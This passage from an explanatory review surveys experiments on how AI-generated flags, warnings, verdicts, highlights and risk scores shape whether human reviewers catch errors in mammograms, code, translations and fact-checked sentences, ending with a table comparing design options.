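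For code, Tufano and colleagues also recommended showing the machine's review last, but they did not test this. Developers seem to prefer seeing it first. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, tried two arrangements with ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar, most of them software engineers. Each person reviewed two of the company's own code changes. In one review, an AI assistant gave them a summary and a list of possible problems before they began. In the other, it responded only when asked.

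Most participants preferred to start with the AI's review, especially when the change was large or the code was unfamiliar. Some preferred the on-demand version for code they knew well. One participant worried about focusing on the AI's suggestions and said, "I feel like maybe I could miss something else". Another thought the tool might cut ten missed issues to two. The researchers didn't measure how many problems anyone found, so the trial can't show which of them was right.

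Reviewers' preferences may well differ from what helps them detect errors. Given the choice, Kunar's students mostly did without the boxes and missed more cancers as a result. Most of the translators who worked with highlights also underrated how much the highlights helped them.

The developers also reasonably wanted the AI's review first so that they could understand what a change was for. A summary can do that without flagging anything. One participant described a compromise in which the AI would summarise the code and the reviewer would look for problems before asking the AI whether there were any more. This would keep most of the convenience and still leave the first search unaided, but the trial did not include it.

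### Warnings

Warning people that software makes mistakes doesn't reliably make them more careful. In the prescribing experiment, a warning did not protect the medical students from misplaced alerts.

*Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested warnings of different strengths on students reading mammograms. Each of its three experiments had 40 participants, half of whom read a message about the benefits of the software's boxes and half a message about the dangers.

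| | Warning about the dangers | Share of images with a target | Effect compared with the message about benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | The boxes can make you miss a cancer | 50% | None |
| Experiment 2 | The boxes are often wrong, so ignore them | 50% | Fewer misses and fewer false alarms when the box was wrong |
| Experiment 3 | Same as experiment 2 | 10% | Fewer false alarms when the box was wrong, but no fewer misses |

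Correct boxes helped even after the strong warning, so students evidently kept using the boxes despite being told to ignore them. But people still did worse when the box was wrong than when it was right. The drop in misses in the second experiment was barely significant (p = 0.04), and it disappeared when cancers were rarer, as they are in practice.

The message about benefits in the last two experiments told students to use the boxes. This may have made them trust the software more, in which case some of the difference between the groups came from the encouragement and not from the warning. A third group with no message would have separated the two effects.

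Images that had a cancer but no box matter most for narrowing, because they are most like an unflagged page. The warnings made no reliable difference on these images in any of the experiments. In the second experiment, students who read the strong warning spent no longer on each image than the others did (1.6 seconds compared with 1.7). They seem to have trusted the boxes less without searching more.

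### Definite wording and verdicts on every page

Some software gives a verdict on a whole image or page instead of marking a place. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested this with 152 students, each of whom read 300 mammograms, 30 of them with a cancer. A message appeared beside the image, so no mark drew the eye to any part of it. The software warned about 20 of the 30 cancers and about 90 of the 270 healthy images. Four groups of students saw different messages:

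| | Message only on suspicious images | Message on every image |
|---|---|---|
| Definite wording | "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Present" or "Cancer Absent" |
| Tentative wording | "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Likely" or "Cancer Not Likely" |

Students missed more cancers when every image carried a message (p = 0.007). An explicit "Cancer Absent" seems to reassure people more than the lack of a warning. A document checker that stamped "no problems found" on each clean page would use the design that led to more misses.

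Definite wording widened the gap between misses on images with a warning and misses on images without one. Patterson and Kunar treat this gap as a measure of over-reliance, but it can also widen because definite wording makes correct warnings more helpful. The group that saw "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others missed the fewest cancers overall. False alarms did not differ reliably between the groups.

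The results on wording are shaky because students who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more of the cancers with a warning than of those without one, and Patterson and Kunar can't explain why. The result on showing messages for every image is more reliable, because showing them only on suspicious images did better despite that group's extra misses. Repeating the experiment with a group that saw no messages would still be useful.

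### What a highlight should mark

A language model builds its output from tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Highlighting the improbable tokens is easy because the model has already computed the probabilities. But a token can be improbable without being wrong. For example, a programmer could choose from many names for a variable, so the model will assign a low probability to any one of them.

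*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared these highlights with ones that mark the tokens a programmer is likely to change. Thirty programmers each corrected three short AI-written programs, one with each kind of highlight and one with none. To choose the tokens likely to be changed, the researchers had earlier asked other programmers to fix the same programs, and highlighted whatever at least four out of six had edited. Both methods highlighted almost the same amount of code in total.

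| | No highlights | Improbable tokens highlighted | Likely edits highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (10-minute limit) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens changed | – | 26% | 65% |
| Other tokens changed | 21% | 19% | 13% |

Programmers were reliably faster when likely edits were highlighted than when improbable tokens were. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance, and the time limit cut off most people in two of the three conditions. Highlighting improbable tokens brought no benefit over plain code on any measure.

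Highlighting likely edits added changes in the right places and, by this measure, took none away elsewhere, so the bottom row does not show narrowing. Programmers with likely edits highlighted changed 13% of the other tokens. Those without highlights changed 21%, but that figure covers all the code, including the tokens that most needed changing. Vasconcelos and colleagues also report that programmers without highlights changed 46.5% of the tokens that the other group saw highlighted. Without those tokens, their change rate for the rest of the code is about 13%, the same as with highlights.

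Changes are only a rough guide to errors, and the experiment had few errors outside the highlights. The highlights also came from people who had already fixed the same programs, an advantage no working checker has, so the result is best read as an upper limit on what highlights can do. Some participants still found them frustrating because they didn't show what was wrong or whether to delete the code or add to it, information that a critique provides.

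### Evidence without a verdict

A critique can give a conclusion, the reasons for it, or only the evidence a reviewer needs to reach one. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested these options at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Paid online raters judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI system, were accurate. An AI fact-checker had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and given a verdict with a confidence level. Ten groups of about 72 raters saw different parts of this output or none of it.

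The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence. It was right about only 60.5% of them, so its mistakes could often mislead people. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, reliably more often than raters who had no help. None of the other displays reliably improved accuracy.

The displays differed most in how people did when the fact-checker was wrong:

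| | Fact-checker's verdict was right | Fact-checker's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% of raters' answers correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations only | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 84–86% correct | Reliably worse than with no help |

The full display helped raters most when the fact-checker was right and harmed them most when it was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. Raters had seen warnings that the information could be misleading. Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor harmed, possibly because the text was so long that people ignored it.

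Each rater had only one sentence to judge, so this experiment is about accepting wrong verdicts, not overlooking errors elsewhere. But it suggests a way to write critiques for longer documents. A flag could show the total on page 4 beside the table from page 12 and leave the reviewer to compare them. If the flag is false, this might do less damage than stating that the total is wrong, which invites the reviewer to agree. The paired highlights that helped bilingual readers compare translations with originals worked in a similar way.

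In a later round with the same pool of raters, people working without help judged 82.7% of the full set of 1,918 sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out. By then the quotations no longer helped, and people did reliably worse with the display of reasoning, verdict and confidence than with no help. A design that suits new reviewers may therefore harm experienced ones.

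### Leaving the confident cases to the software

Jain and colleagues also tested showing people only the 280 sentences for which the software's answer was uncertain, and using the software's answers for the other 1,638. Having several raters vote on each uncertain sentence, with quotations to help them, raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the software alone.

The published figures imply that the software made about 236 mistakes in total. About 125 of them were in sentences no person saw, and these made up about three-quarters of the errors that remained at the end. Sending those sentences to people wouldn't have helped on average, since the raters' majority answers on them were right only about 82% of the time, compared with 92% for the software. The arrangement is sensible if the aim is high average accuracy, but it means that nobody checks for errors where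 the software is confident, and these are the errors that reviewers of a contract or a prescription are supposed to catch. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be smaller on new material.

### Showing reviewers where they have looked

If reviewers miss errors because they skip parts of the material, software could show them those parts. Drew and Williams (2017), in *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful*, tested this idea in six experiments with 109 people. Participants searched pictures, usually of outdoor scenes, for a faint coloured shape while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze.

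In three experiments, people could press a key to tint the areas they had already looked at or the areas they hadn't. In another, a grey mask covered the whole picture, and each part cleared only as people looked at it. In the last two, people gave an answer, saw the ten areas they had looked at the least, and could then change their answer.

Five of the six experiments showed no benefit. The mask made people take much longer without finding more. In the sixth experiment, one of those with a second look, people found 80% of the targets with the feedback and 71% without it. But the feedback had highlighted the target's location on only about 8% of the pictures that contained one, and people did no better on those. When Drew and Williams repeated the experiment with more frequent targets, the benefit disappeared (87% and 86%). They concluded that the positive result was probably a fluke.

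This fits the finding that the Dutch radiologists had looked at most of the cancers they missed. The result may not hold for documents, where skipping probably matters more. A document viewer can record which pages a reviewer opened, and for how long, without an eye-tracker. These records would show skipped pages but not careless reading, and reviewers might learn to scroll slowly enough to appear to be reading.

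### Risk signals designed by programmers

In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues at Lund University and the software company JetBrains held workshops with 17 programmers on reviewing large changes written by AI. Seven of the programmers returned to sketch the tools they wanted. Participants thought the most dangerous problem was judging how far to trust each part of the code, since the AI presents all of it with the same confidence.

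Their design has three levels. A reviewer starts with an overview of the whole change, then assesses one file at a time, and finally examines small groups of edits that belong together. At the file level, two kinds of signal suggest where to look:

- Risk scores for files and lines, based on how often programmers have changed them before. Code that people rarely touch counts as riskier.
- An AI "judge" that checks for bugs, false claims and security problems and shows its verdicts as traffic lights. Red and yellow areas get closer inspection, and green means that the code is probably correct.

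The researchers then built a prototype and showed an animated demonstration to practitioners in an online survey. They discarded 54 of the 97 responses because these appeared to come from language models. Of the other 43 respondents, 72% said they would use such a tool and 63% expected it to reduce review effort. Nobody used the prototype to review code, so the study gives no evidence of how many bugs it would help people find.

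Risk scores, like Gherald's, may affect reviewers differently from green lights because they only direct attention. A green light is a claim that code is sound, similar to the "Cancer Absent" message in the mammogram experiments. Heander and colleagues recognise that the judge can be wrong and suggest that the interface express its verdicts as probabilities. But tentative wording did not reduce the number of cancers that students missed, so presenting probabilities may not be enough. Showing red and yellow lights and leaving everything else blank would be a simple alternative to test.

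### Planted errors and estimates of what flags miss

Some options directly address unflagged errors, but researchers don't seem to have tested them as remedies for narrowing. One is to plant errors in the unflagged text during ordinary work and then tell reviewers which ones they missed. This might stop reviewers from assuming that unflagged pages are clean, much as the obvious mistakes that Zouhar and colleagues hid among translations seem to have reduced annotators' trust in the AI for a while.

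Planting errors is possible even in medicine. Kunar describes an experiment in which Evans and colleagues slipped a mammogram with a known cancer into normal clinical reading, and trained readers missed it 30% of the time. A company could use the same method to measure *b*, the share of unflagged errors its reviewers catch, which the break-even calculation depends on, but it would need to plant many errors. If a reviewer catches 4 out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. With 40 out of 100, the range is about 30% to 50%, so the method suits a whole team better than one person.

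Reviewers would spend time on planted errors and might start looking mainly for those kinds. Someone also has to remove every planted error afterwards. In a discharge summary, a false dose left in by accident could do more harm than the narrowing.

The other option is to tell reviewers roughly how many errors the flags have missed. If a checker raises *F* flags with precision *p* and recall *q*, it has found about *pF* real errors. These are a share *q* of the total, so the number it has missed is about

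*pF*(1 − *q*) / *q*.

Six flags at 67% precision and 40% recall mean that the software missed about six errors in the 30-page report. Telling the reviewer that about six errors remain unflagged is more specific than warning that the software can be wrong, and it gives the reviewer a reason to keep reading.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the figure for recall, which usually comes from planted errors in other documents. About nine errors would remain if the true recall for this kind of report were 30%, but fewer than three if it were 60%. The formula also gives zero for a document with no flags, even though a poor checker may have missed every error in it. For those documents, the software would have to show the average number of errors it misses in similar ones.

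It is unclear whether showing reviewers an estimate of how many errors remain would help, since accurate symbols for the chance of a weapon did not reliably change how many weapons the luggage searchers missed. A low estimate could also do harm, because a reviewer told that one error remains may stop after finding one.

### The options compared

| Choice | Evidence | Tested on | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
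| Show flags after a full first pass | Fewer misses than with flags from the start, mainly where the flag was wrong (Kunar) | Images | Reviewers miss more of the correctly flagged errors. They may also take less care on the first pass |
| Show flags only on request | People asked on 34% of images and missed more than with flags from the start (Kunar) | Images | Reviewers lose the help of flags they don't ask for |
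| Start with the AI's full review | Developers mostly preferred it, but nobody measured detection (Aðalsteinsson and colleagues) | Code | May steer the reviewer's own search |
| Give a mild warning | No effect (Kunar and Watson) | Images | Almost none |
| Give a strong warning | Fewer false alarms. Fewer misses only when targets were common (Kunar and Watson) | Images | Tells people to ignore flags that are often useful |
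| Use tentative wording | A smaller gap between flagged and unflagged images, but no fewer misses overall (Patterson and Kunar) | Images | May weaken correct flags |
| Give a verdict on every page | More misses than with warnings on suspicious images only (Patterson and Kunar) | Images | False reassurance |
| Highlight likely edits, not improbable tokens | Faster work and about as many changes elsewhere (Vasconcelos and colleagues) | Short programs | Needs records of past corrections |
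| Show evidence without a verdict | Helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, until raters gained practice (Jain and colleagues) | Single sentences | Less help when the AI is right |
| Show people only what the software is unsure about | Higher average accuracy (Jain and colleagues) | Single sentences | Nobody checks the software's confident mistakes |
| Show reviewers where they have looked | No reliable benefit in six experiments (Drew and Williams) | Images | Needs an eye-tracker. One version made searches much longer |
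| Show risk scores and traffic lights | Programmers liked a demonstration, but nobody measured detection (Heander and colleagues) | Code, by survey only | Green lights may reassure too much |
| Plant errors in unflagged text | Untested as a remedy for narrowing | – | Reviewers' time, and the risk of leaving an error in |
| State how many errors the flags probably miss | Untested | – | Needs a reliable figure for recall. A low number may reassure |
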